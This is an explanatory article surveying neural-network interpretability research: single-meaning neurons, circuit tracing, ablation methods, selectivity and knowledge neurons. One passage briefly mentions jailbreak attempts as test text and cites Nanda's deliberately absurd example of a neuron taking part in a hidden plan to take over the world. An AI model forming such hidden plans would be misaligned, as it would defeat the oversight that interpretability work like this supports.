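The cat and car neuron is the more famous case. Cammarata writes that he had seen its grid of images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing it might show, and saw a V shape. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate the neuron, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics'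 *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no readable neurons in the last layers of InceptionV1. His explanation is that the architecture made those layers overflow and weak tools made the result look worse. To test this, he retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

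Because only the architecture changed, this is good evidence that architecture affects how readable the neurons are, but weaker evidence about why the original's neurons were harder to read. SoLU also made more neurons readable by changing the architecture, and its designers chose it to discourage superposition. Cammarata's changes might have unintentionally reduced superposition too.

Cammarata also ran a more direct test, training versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated features in one neuron when they run out of neurons, small networks should have the most arbitrary mixtures. He found instead that neurons in small networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars.

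The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim is not convinced by the experiments with very small layers, including one that retrained a layer down to ten neurons. He says that superposition works well only with large numbers of neurons, so he would not have expected to see it there. Geometry supports his view, because two random directions in a space with n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. Features would therefore interfere with each other much more in the small layer than in a large one.

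But superposition can occur in small layers, since five neurons in the toy models represented eight features when each feature was present 5–8% of the time. The features of real photographs may be too common for superposition, or a classifier with 1,000 categories may not need more features than it has neurons. Either would explain Cammarata's result, but we could then infer little from that result about language models, which have to represent an enormous number of rare things.

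### An audit of language neurons

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with gated neurons, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

He also says that these percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

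Some apparent second meanings were errors in the auditing tool's results. The tool used only the text before each token, so it didn't show that the *Titanic* neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. In another model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and when he translated the Bengali, it also pointed to "pr". The decoding is the more convincing check because Base64 has only one correct decoding, which could easily have been something else, whereas a translator can usually choose among several English words.

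Cammarata contrasts his results with OpenAI's 2023 automated project, which he started. By its most generous measure, that project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. But thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the count behind the older figure: GPT-4 wrote short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. That standard corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.71 between predicted and real activations, and a neuron with only one meaning can still fall short of it.

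A better comparison comes from the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2023) | Neurons whose description captured over half the variance | 1.7% |
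| GPT-2 XL (2026) | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (2026) | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Retrained InceptionV1 (2026) | Last-layer neurons that are easy to interpret | 99–100% |

The two GPT-2 XL figures are for the same neurons, so the increase must come from the tools and the criterion. With a sample of 500, chance accounts for only about four percentage points either way. To know how much of the increase is due to better tools, someone would have to apply one criterion to both sets of descriptions.

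The difference between 70% and 90% is also hard to interpret because the Qwen audit counts each pole separately, while GPT-2 XL has no gated neurons. Suppose every neuron in a gated model responded to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative. All of its poles would have a single job even though none of its neurons did. There are good reasons to treat the poles separately, but doing so can raise the percentage.

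According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The essay counts a wide range of things as one concept. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron for the feeling of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. The neuron may respond to exactly that, but when descriptions can be this specific, it is easier to find one that fits a neuron's strongest examples by chance, so testing the description on new text matters more.

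Cammarata answers that the exact percentage isn't very important. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and he thinks it matters more why those meanings share a neuron. This is a reasonable defence of recursive generalization, which doesn't need every neuron to have exactly one meaning. But it also largely concedes Nanda's point about the criterion, because "one main job" then includes neurons that many researchers would call polysemantic.

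### Grouping a neuron's uses by circuit

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many small MLPs. Cammarata is one of the five researchers, so the paper is not an independent check on the essay, but it replaces much of the essay's reading of examples with measurements.

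They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert MLPs on each run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model's typical probability for the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Neurons had most of their influence in the roughly 6% of cases where their activation was most strongly positive or negative (above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd).

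This partly answers a concern Heimersheim raised before the companion paper came out, that an explanation based on a neuron's strongest examples could be plausible but incomplete. He gave the essay's Christmas neuron as a case where he was not yet satisfied. If the weak activations matter little, leaving them out of the explanation is less of a problem.

However, the average loss can hide large effects on particular tasks. Tigges and colleagues have a section on restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those in which both terms of a gated neuron are negative. These activations tend to be small because a negative gate input limits the first term, though a large second term can make up for it. A rule that keeps only large activations will therefore remove many of them. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, for example, does something distinctive when both terms are negative.

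The pruning result also doesn't favour either explanation of mixed neurons. Superposition assumes that features are rarely present and predicts many small activations caused by interference. A model could lose much of that interference without harm.

For the question of meaning, Tigges and colleagues changed what they were counting. They accept that calling a neuron monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what one regards as a single concept, so they looked first at its computational functions and only second at whether the texts that activate it are similar. Their method has three main steps:

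1. For an important activation, trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result. This is the neuron's subcircuit in that context.
2. Cluster the subcircuits. Each cluster is a mode, a recurring way in which the model uses the neuron.
3. Describe each mode in words, and work out how much it matters to the model.

Suppose a neuron fires on "Denver" and on "Rocky Mountains". The two activations belong to one mode if the same earlier neurons cause them and they affect the same later neurons. If both the earlier and later neurons differ, the activations belong to two modes, even if a person can think of a phrase that covers both terms.

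They found that most neurons have either one mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal importance. When several modes mattered, there were only a few. This is more useful than the essay's 90% because it doesn't depend only on whether somebody can see a connection between examples. However, researchers still have to choose how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one mode.

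The clustering might also make any direction in activation space look tidy, since text itself has a lot of structure. Tigges and colleagues therefore ran baselines with random directions. Random directions in InceptionV1 often seem interpretable too, and this has misled people before. The baselines measure how much further a neuron's activations reduce to a few modes than a random direction's do. Without such a difference, having few modes would be no reason to prefer neurons over any other set of axes.

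Modes also help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron seldom adds two unrelated concepts at once, while other studies found that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Both findings can hold for a neuron with two modes, because it may use only one mode in any given passage.

One of Tigges and colleagues' examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", and Colorado has tornadoes, but such connections are easy to suggest after the fact and don't show why the neuron responds to both. Recursive generalization predicts that one mode grew out of the other, and tracking the neuron during training could show whether it did.

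### Predicting, simulating and provoking a neuron

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

That is a high figure, but random text is easy to tell apart from the neuron's passages. A judge given the description "Colorado" will separate those passages from recipes and football reports even if the neuron responds only to Denver. Passages about Utah, or about parts of Colorado far from Denver, would be a harder test. Neurons that rarely fire create another problem. If a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, the judge will find 95 of the 100 but will also wrongly pick 4,995 of the others,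 so fewer than 2% of its picks will be correct.

The simulation test is closer to the causal score that OpenAI's researchers proposed in 2023 than to their usual correlation. The test replaces a neuron's real activations with simulated ones and measures how much of the damage from removing the neuron this undoes. For strong activations, the simulations undid 73% of the damage that the best replacement could undo. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best replacement could undo only 0.008 of this, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation undid 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

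This result shows that the descriptions contain information the model depends on, which Huang and colleagues mostly failed to find in the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. The studies used different models and tests, so part of the improvement may come from the test. The result also can't be compared directly with the earlier correlations of 0.15 to 0.66.

The last test is the closest equivalent to feature visualization for text. A language model used the neurons' descriptions to write passages that activated them more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that captured only a correlate of the real cause would be unlikely to produce such strong activations.

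The test can't detect meanings that the description leaves out. An agent told that a neuron detects Colorado will write about Colorado, and may set a record for activation without discovering that the neuron also responds to tornadoes. Geirhos and colleagues made a similar point about images when they proved that knowing where a function reaches its maximum reveals little about its other values.

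Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but conclude that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions that a short description can capture. This claim is more modest than the one the title of Cammarata's essay suggests, and their evidence supports it better.

### Unfamiliar text and more facts than neurons

The choice of text affects all of these results. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but asks what prompts and documents it used. One of the original reasons for studying a model's internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen, so explaining a neuron on familiar text is not enough. The post suggests several harder kinds of text:

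- made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens, which cause models to behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasize in training
- attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules

The post also proposes that an explanation should help people predict the model's behavior better than they could from reading the prompt. Neurons that only indicate the topic of a passage would not meet this standard.

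This concern has a precedent in BERT, where a neuron could seem to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Similarly, a neuron with one meaning in ordinary web text might have a second in jailbreak attempts. The synthesized passages don't answer this objection, because they go beyond the original corpus only in a direction that the description already suggests.

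Nanda has a related worry that researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a full picture, according to Hindustan Times. A neuron for pointed objects could, in principle, be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but there are far too many possible combinations to check. Tracing subcircuits reveals combinations that a list of top examples would miss, but only those that occur in the texts the researchers use.

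Heimersheim thinks that neurons will not be enough for understanding language models, even if many neurons have one meaning. His main reason is that language models seem to carry out more independent computations, such as looking up facts, than they have neurons. He says that he disagrees with Arora and colleagues, and with Cammarata, about this.

He gives the details in *StefanHex's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport", since many other people are called Michael and the same person has many other properties. A single ReLU neuron can do a simple version of this. If x and y are 1 when "Michael" and "Jordan" are present and 0 otherwise, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are present. But if each fact needed its own neuron, GPT-2 XL could store at most 307,200 facts.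 Heimersheim thinks models get around this limit by computation in superposition, in which many such operations share fewer neurons. The toy models' main experiments were about storing features in superposition rather than computing with them.

The argument is plausible, but it relies on an estimate of how many independent computations a model performs, which nobody has counted reliably. Facts may also share neurons without giving each neuron an arbitrary mixture of meanings. For example, a neuron for basketball players and one for famous people called Michael could each contribute to thousands of facts. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts are spread over neurons for related concepts fits this possibility. So Heimersheim may well be right that researchers have to study many neurons together, even if Cammarata is right about what most of them respond to individually.

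Heimersheim likes the idea of recursive generalization, though he finds the name confusing. He gives the example of a neuron that first represents meadows. When the network later learns about dogs, tennis balls and flowers, the neuron may help represent them because it was already active in photographs that contained them. This example somewhat weakens the contrast with superposition. Dogs and flowers are related only because people photograph them in the same places, so ordinary learning could still produce a neuron whose meanings look unrelated.

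### When "V shape" is more than a new label

Almost any set of things has something in common, so finding a phrase that covers a neuron's examples is not enough to show that the neuron has one meaning. A reader replying to Heimersheim in *StefanHex's Shortform* applies this to the cat and car neuron. Cat faces and car fronts are both fronts of four-limbed, forward-moving objects with two circles above a line. People have no word for that category, though they have one for V shapes. The reader thinks calling a neuron monosemantic because its examples fit a familiar human concept describes the observer more than the network. Even a neuron that responded only to cat faces would group together kittens, lions and drawings of Garfield.

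This is a good objection to counting words. It doesn't apply to a description that makes predictions which could turn out wrong. "V shape" and "cats and cars" both cover the original examples, but they make different predictions about other images:

| Image | "V shape" predicts | "Cats and cars" predicts | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a pool table | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Nose of a bullet train | Fires | Silent | Fires |
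| Snail's shell | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Dobermann's face | Unclear | Silent | Silent |

The pool table and the train favour the V shape, while the snail's shell fits both descriptions. The dobermann shows how loosely "pointed" can be applied. Many dobermanns have pointed ears and a narrow muzzle, so someone who knew only that the neuron detects pointed objects might have expected it to fire. If researchers decide afterwards that a dobermann's face isn't pointed in the relevant way, they can no longer use the description to predict when the neuron fires. They also need to define what counts as a V before they look at the activations, for example by drawing Vs with a range of angles and sizes.

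If the V shape is all that matters, a plain drawing of a V should activate the neuron about as strongly as a cat does. Cats and cars with rounded outlines are just as important to test, and they should not activate it much. If they activated it strongly, the V shape would only be something that usually accompanies the neuron's triggers.

The images synthesized in 2020 to activate this neuron give some reason to doubt the strictest version of the V-shape account, because they included whiskers and furry legs. If the neuron responded only to a V, the images wouldn't need whiskers, and it isn't obvious why they would include cat legs. Cammarata's revision, in which the neuron still detects cats and cars, fits those images better. On that account, a V shape activates the neuron, and details typical of cats or cars activate it further.

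How common V shapes are also matters. If they appear in 10% of image patches and the neuron is strongly active on 0.5% of patches, then at least 95% of the patches with V shapes don't strongly activate it. "V shape" by itself would then be much too broad a description, though it might still correctly identify what the triggers share.

The connections can settle what the images leave open. InceptionV1's neurons add up the contributions of earlier neurons, so researchers can see why the neuron fires on a cat and why it fires on a car. Here are two invented possibilities:

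| | Image | From slanted edges | From fur and whiskers | From lights and metal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Cat | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| | Car | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Separate causes | Cat | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| | Car | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The neuron's activations are the same in both cases, but the cosine between the contributions for the cat and the car is 36/37 (0.97) with a shared cause and 1/37 (0.03) with separate causes. In the first case, "V shape" names what makes the neuron fire. In the second, the neuron contains a cat detector and a car detector, and "V shape" is only a new label for the pair. Tigges and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models with their subcircuits, which also take account of how later neurons use the result.

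*Curve Detectors* had used a similar standard for weak activations. The researchers did not count a curve neuron's weak responses to edges and angles as a second meaning, because they are a natural extension of the network's algorithm for detecting curves. A shared mechanism linked the responses, whether or not people have a word for what edges, angles and curves have in common.

The "do it yourself" neuron is harder to explain with one meaning. "Iy" and "diy" share letters, and "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning, but "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither. A description based on spelling would miss the full phrase, and one based on home improvement would miss most words that contain "iy". The neuron's history explains why it responds to all three, so the combination isn't arbitrary, but anyone predicting when it will fire still has to know about each one.

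## What happens when a neuron is removed or forced on

A neuron's causal importance is how much the model's output changes when the neuron's activation is changed and nothing else is directly altered. Selectivity is different because it describes only when the neuron fires. A channel that fires only on waterfalls is highly selective, but it has little causal importance if later layers give it almost no weight or if several other channels also detect waterfalls. A neuron that fires on nearly every input can still be necessary for every prediction.

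A neuron's importance also depends on what one measures. One may matter a great deal for recognizing bedrooms but not for recognizing anything else. Much of the disagreement among the early image studies arose because they measured different things.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Removing a neuron, or ablating it, means replacing its activation with some other number, and researchers have to choose which. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compare four choices:

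- zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero
- mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset
- resampling, which uses the activation from a different input
- peak ablation, their own proposal, which uses the neuron's most common value.

Two invented neurons show why the choice matters. Each has a resting value on 90% of inputs and a higher value on the other 10%:

| Resting value | Value when triggered | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Peak ablation | Resampling |
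|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 5.2 | 5 | 5 or 7 |

For the neuron that rests at 0, zero ablation changes nothing on inputs where it was already inactive, while mean ablation adds a little activity on all of those inputs. The neuron that rests at 5 never takes the value 0. Setting it to 0 removes the information it carried, but also gives the later layers activations that did not occur in training, and we can't separate the damage caused by each.

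Pochinkov and colleagues tested the methods on the coordinates of attention heads' outputs, not on MLP neurons. They ablated a random half of these coordinates in the language model Mistral 7B, which normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with mean ablation, 48% with zero ablation and 18–27% with resampling. The resampled activations came from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text. Researchers who study one behaviour usually take them from a closely matched input, such as "the parent" for "the parents", so that little besides grammatical number changes. The low scores therefore don't count against resampling from matched inputs.

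Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found the opposite in an image network, where setting channels to their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. This is probably because their network used ReLU, which made zero an ordinary value for its channels. No ablation method is neutral, and results from studies that used different methods are hard to compare.

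### How other neurons can hide a role

Suppose a model's right answer leads the runner-up by 5 points, and two neurons each add 4 points to that lead. Removing one neuron cuts the lead to 1, so the model's answer stays the same. Removing both puts the right answer 3 points behind, so the model's answer changes. Someone who removes one neuron at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the right answer depends on keeping at least one of them.

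In recurrent language networks, removing the sentiment neuron barely affected a classifier's performance, but a single number unit was essential for some sentences. A small effect from one ablation is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no role, while a large effect is much better evidence that it has one, provided the replacement value was reasonable.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another limitation of ablation, one that better replacement values can't fix. Because the rest of the network learned its weights with the neuron present, ablation can show that the trained network relies on a selective neuron, but not that the network had to learn one to do its task well. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested whether selective neurons were necessary by penalizing class selectivity during training.

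### Selective channels and important channels in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (A − B) / (A + B),

where A is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and B is its average on all other classes. A channel that averages 6 on waterfalls and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if all classes activate the neuron equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

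Researchers zeroed one neuron or channel at a time and recorded how much the error on test images rose. They then calculated the rank correlation between selectivity and damage, which would be 1 if removing a more selective neuron always did more damage. The correlation was only 0.095 in a small network that reads handwritten digits. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than the others.

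Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective neurons may even harm a network, and that studying networks through them may be misleading. As some further support, they found that among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removal of channels better than the five that did worst. They also found that batch normalization made networks more robust to ablation while making their channels less selective.

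But they measured selectivity for the classes in the final answer, not for features such as edges or fur, a limitation they acknowledge. An edge detector in an early layer responds to cats, ships and lorries alike, so it has a low score even though much of the network may depend on it. This could explain why the negative correlation was concentrated in early layers. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites a consistent result from Ukita, who found that removing channels selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

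The other limitation is that they averaged the damage over all classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured each class separately. One channel in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes responds to beds. Zeroing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point drop on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and for more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on some class by at least 10 points.

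The worst of 365 classes will always show some drop by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random directions in the same layer, and the largest drops were smaller. The affected classes also made sense. Removing the waterfall channel caused the largest drop for waterfalls, and fountains and hot springs were among the next most affected classes.

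Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy. But removing these channels did more damage to accuracy on the class that each channel affected most. Zhou and colleagues also used a channel's matches to labelled concepts to predict which class would suffer most. The prediction was right for 39% of channels in networks that the predictor had not seen in training, which is far better than chance with 365 classes.

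Removing several channels together makes the effect much clearer. When Zhou and colleagues removed the channels that a class depended on most, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five channels and more than 40 after ten. Removing random channels made almost no difference. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes another study in which selectivity seemed unhelpful when researchers removed single units but mildly beneficial when they removed many, and attributes the difference to redundancy.

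Training affects how much redundancy there is. Zhou and colleagues trained one network with dropout, which switches off a random half of the layer's channels at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. With information spread more evenly, removing a single channel did much less damage to any class, and far fewer of the layer's channels matched a concept when tested with Network Dissection.

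### Scenes with fewer trees and more doors

Bau and colleagues asked whether a small group of channels could account for a whole class. They used VGG-16 trained on scenes and measured how well it distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by the damage each did on its own, using the training images, and then tested groups on new images:

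| Channels zeroed | Ski-resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The last row shows that the 20 most important channels are nearly enough to recognize ski resorts without the other 492. The pattern held for other scenes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing all the others lowered it by only 3.6 points. Channels that were important to many classes also matched labelled concepts better than those important to one class or none.

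Silencing groups of units also has predictable effects in a network trained without class labels. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that silencing face-selective units harmed recognition most for the categories that activated those units most (correlation −0.61). Silencing face units only in the earlier layers sharply reduced the response to faces in a later layer, so the units in different layers form a connected path.

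Ablation in an image generator has an effect visible in the picture, whereas in a classifier it can only make an answer worse or different. Bau and colleagues studied a generator that draws outdoor scenes with churches, and zeroed the 20 channels that best matched trees in one layer. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 generated pictures. Buildings stayed as they were, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that trees had hidden.

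Almost half of the tree area survived, so other channels must also help produce trees. Many channels can match one kind of object. *GAN Dissection* (2018) counts 65 sofa channels out of 512 in one layer of a living-room generator. It also ranks channels by the effect of removing them instead of by how well they match an object, because a good match doesn't show that a channel causes the object to appear.

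Bau and colleagues also forced on the 20 channels that best matched doors, setting them to a high value at a chosen place in the picture. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size and style suited the wall. Doors appeared most readily where there had been a window. In a tree or in the sky, the same activations produced almost no doors. The result therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the 20 channels, evidently because later layers combine the two.

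### Knowledge neurons

Language models have no list of classes, so researchers choose a behaviour and measure the probability of the expected word. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, chose facts. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and looked for MLP neurons that raise the probability of the right answer. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients:

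score = activation × average slope of the answer's probability as the activation rises from 0 to its actual value.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2, and raising it from 0 to 2 would raise the probability of "Dublin" from 30% to 50%. The average slope is 0.10 and the score is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. For each sentence, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score. They then compared several wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons found for most of those wordings. This left an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000 in the model. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none.

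When Dai and colleagues zeroed a fact's neurons, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% of its value, for example from 50% to about 35%. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing the same number of neurons chosen for their high activity lowered it by only 1.5%. These active neurons were also about as active on random text as on sentences that stated the fact, so strong activity was a poor guide to importance.

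The 29% is less impressive than it looks because Dai and colleagues selected neurons for nearly the same effect that they went on to measure. If the other neurons stay fixed, a neuron's score equals how much the answer's probability falls when the neuron is set to zero (0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 in the example). A more independent check used text from the web. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and a masked-out "Dublin", and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the first half.

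They also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output vectors and adding a multiple of the new answer's. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the neurons influence the model's answers, although about two-thirds of the edits failed.

### What the critics found

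Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accept that "knowledge neurons" affect a model's output but dispute that they store knowledge. They found that changing these neurons' activations shifted the model's output probabilities but rarely changed its top prediction.

They also applied the same search to grammar. Using sentences like "Carl cures those horses", they found one neuron in BERT that supports both "this" and "that", and another that supports both "these" and "those". The method locates grammatical number as well as it locates facts. This result challenges the name "knowledge neuron" more than the experiment, since a neuron for plural words can be as real and influential as one for capital cities. But it means that finding a few neurons that support an answer is not evidence of a special store for facts.

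Niu and colleagues' strictest tests check whether an edit to one fact carries over to related prompts. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. If an edit adds a fact about treating a toothache, the model should also apply it to "tooth pain". ROME, a well-known method that edits MLP weights directly, failed both tests. The researchers conclude that MLP layers store patterns in how words follow one another, and that attention needs more study.

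Edits may also fail because a model stores the same fact more than once. Chen, Cao and Chen (2024) report that different sets of knowledge neurons can hold the same fact, so one set can substitute for another. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) then tested whether different wordings of a question lead to the same neurons. For each fact, they divided the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the number found for at least one. If three wordings give the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, two of the six neurons recur and the score is 0.33.

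In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the study's cut-off with all three search methods, compared with 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but editing gave similar results. Erasing the neurons found for one wording of a low-scoring fact had little effect on other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all wordings had an effect across wordings, but it roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. For most facts in this model, the neurons seem to be specific to how the question is worded.

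Scoring neurons by the probability of the right answer alone is also a problem, because a neuron may raise the probabilities of the right and wrong answers together, as Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. They give the model multiple-choice questions and score neurons by the probability of the right option relative to the other three. They also keep the neurons with the most negative scores, which hinder the task, so that they can silence those while doubling the helpful ones.

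### Keeping a few hundred neurons and ablating the rest

Arora and colleagues reversed the usual experiment by keeping a small set of neurons, which they call a circuit, and replacing the activations of all the others with their averages. If the model still behaves normally, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured m, the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one, and used two formulas:

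faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

Suppose the difference between the verb scores is 5.0 in the full model and 1.0 with nothing, meaning that every neuron is set to its average value. With only the circuit it is 4.8, and with everything except the circuit it is 1.4. Faithfulness is (4.8 − 1.0)/(5.0 − 1.0) = 0.95, so the circuit reproduces 95% of the behaviour. Completeness is (1.4 − 1.0)/4.0 = 0.10, so 10% remains without the circuit. Despite its name, completeness should be close to 0. A high value would mean that neurons outside the circuit can do the same job, so completeness is a direct check for backup.

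Arora and colleagues chose a circuit by scoring every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the highest-scoring neurons on 40 new pairs. With integrated gradients as the score, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. They then switched to RelP, which holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed for a given input so that one backward pass gives all the scores. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is close to the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed for the same task. The advantage of activations over MLP outputs also appeared in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama with zero ablation, so it doesn't depend on replacing activations with their averages.

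Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each word of the sentence, so the circuit may have fewer than 200 distinct neurons. It contains only MLP neurons, and attention still moves information between words. The sentences follow four simple templates, and a circuit for agreement in ordinary prose might be larger.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor, which could be negative. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other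 states. Changing the activations of any group except the one for the general idea of a state changed the top answer.

They then scaled a single neuron, the "say a capital" neuron L23/N8079−, between zero and twice its normal activation. This was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas, in most of the 50 questions. The neuron's automatic description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, which barely indicates how much the answer depends on the neuron.

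### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. They ran ten million passages through the model and, for each one, found the five neurons in every layer that most influenced the next token. They then linked neurons that were influential together more often than chance would predict, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities.

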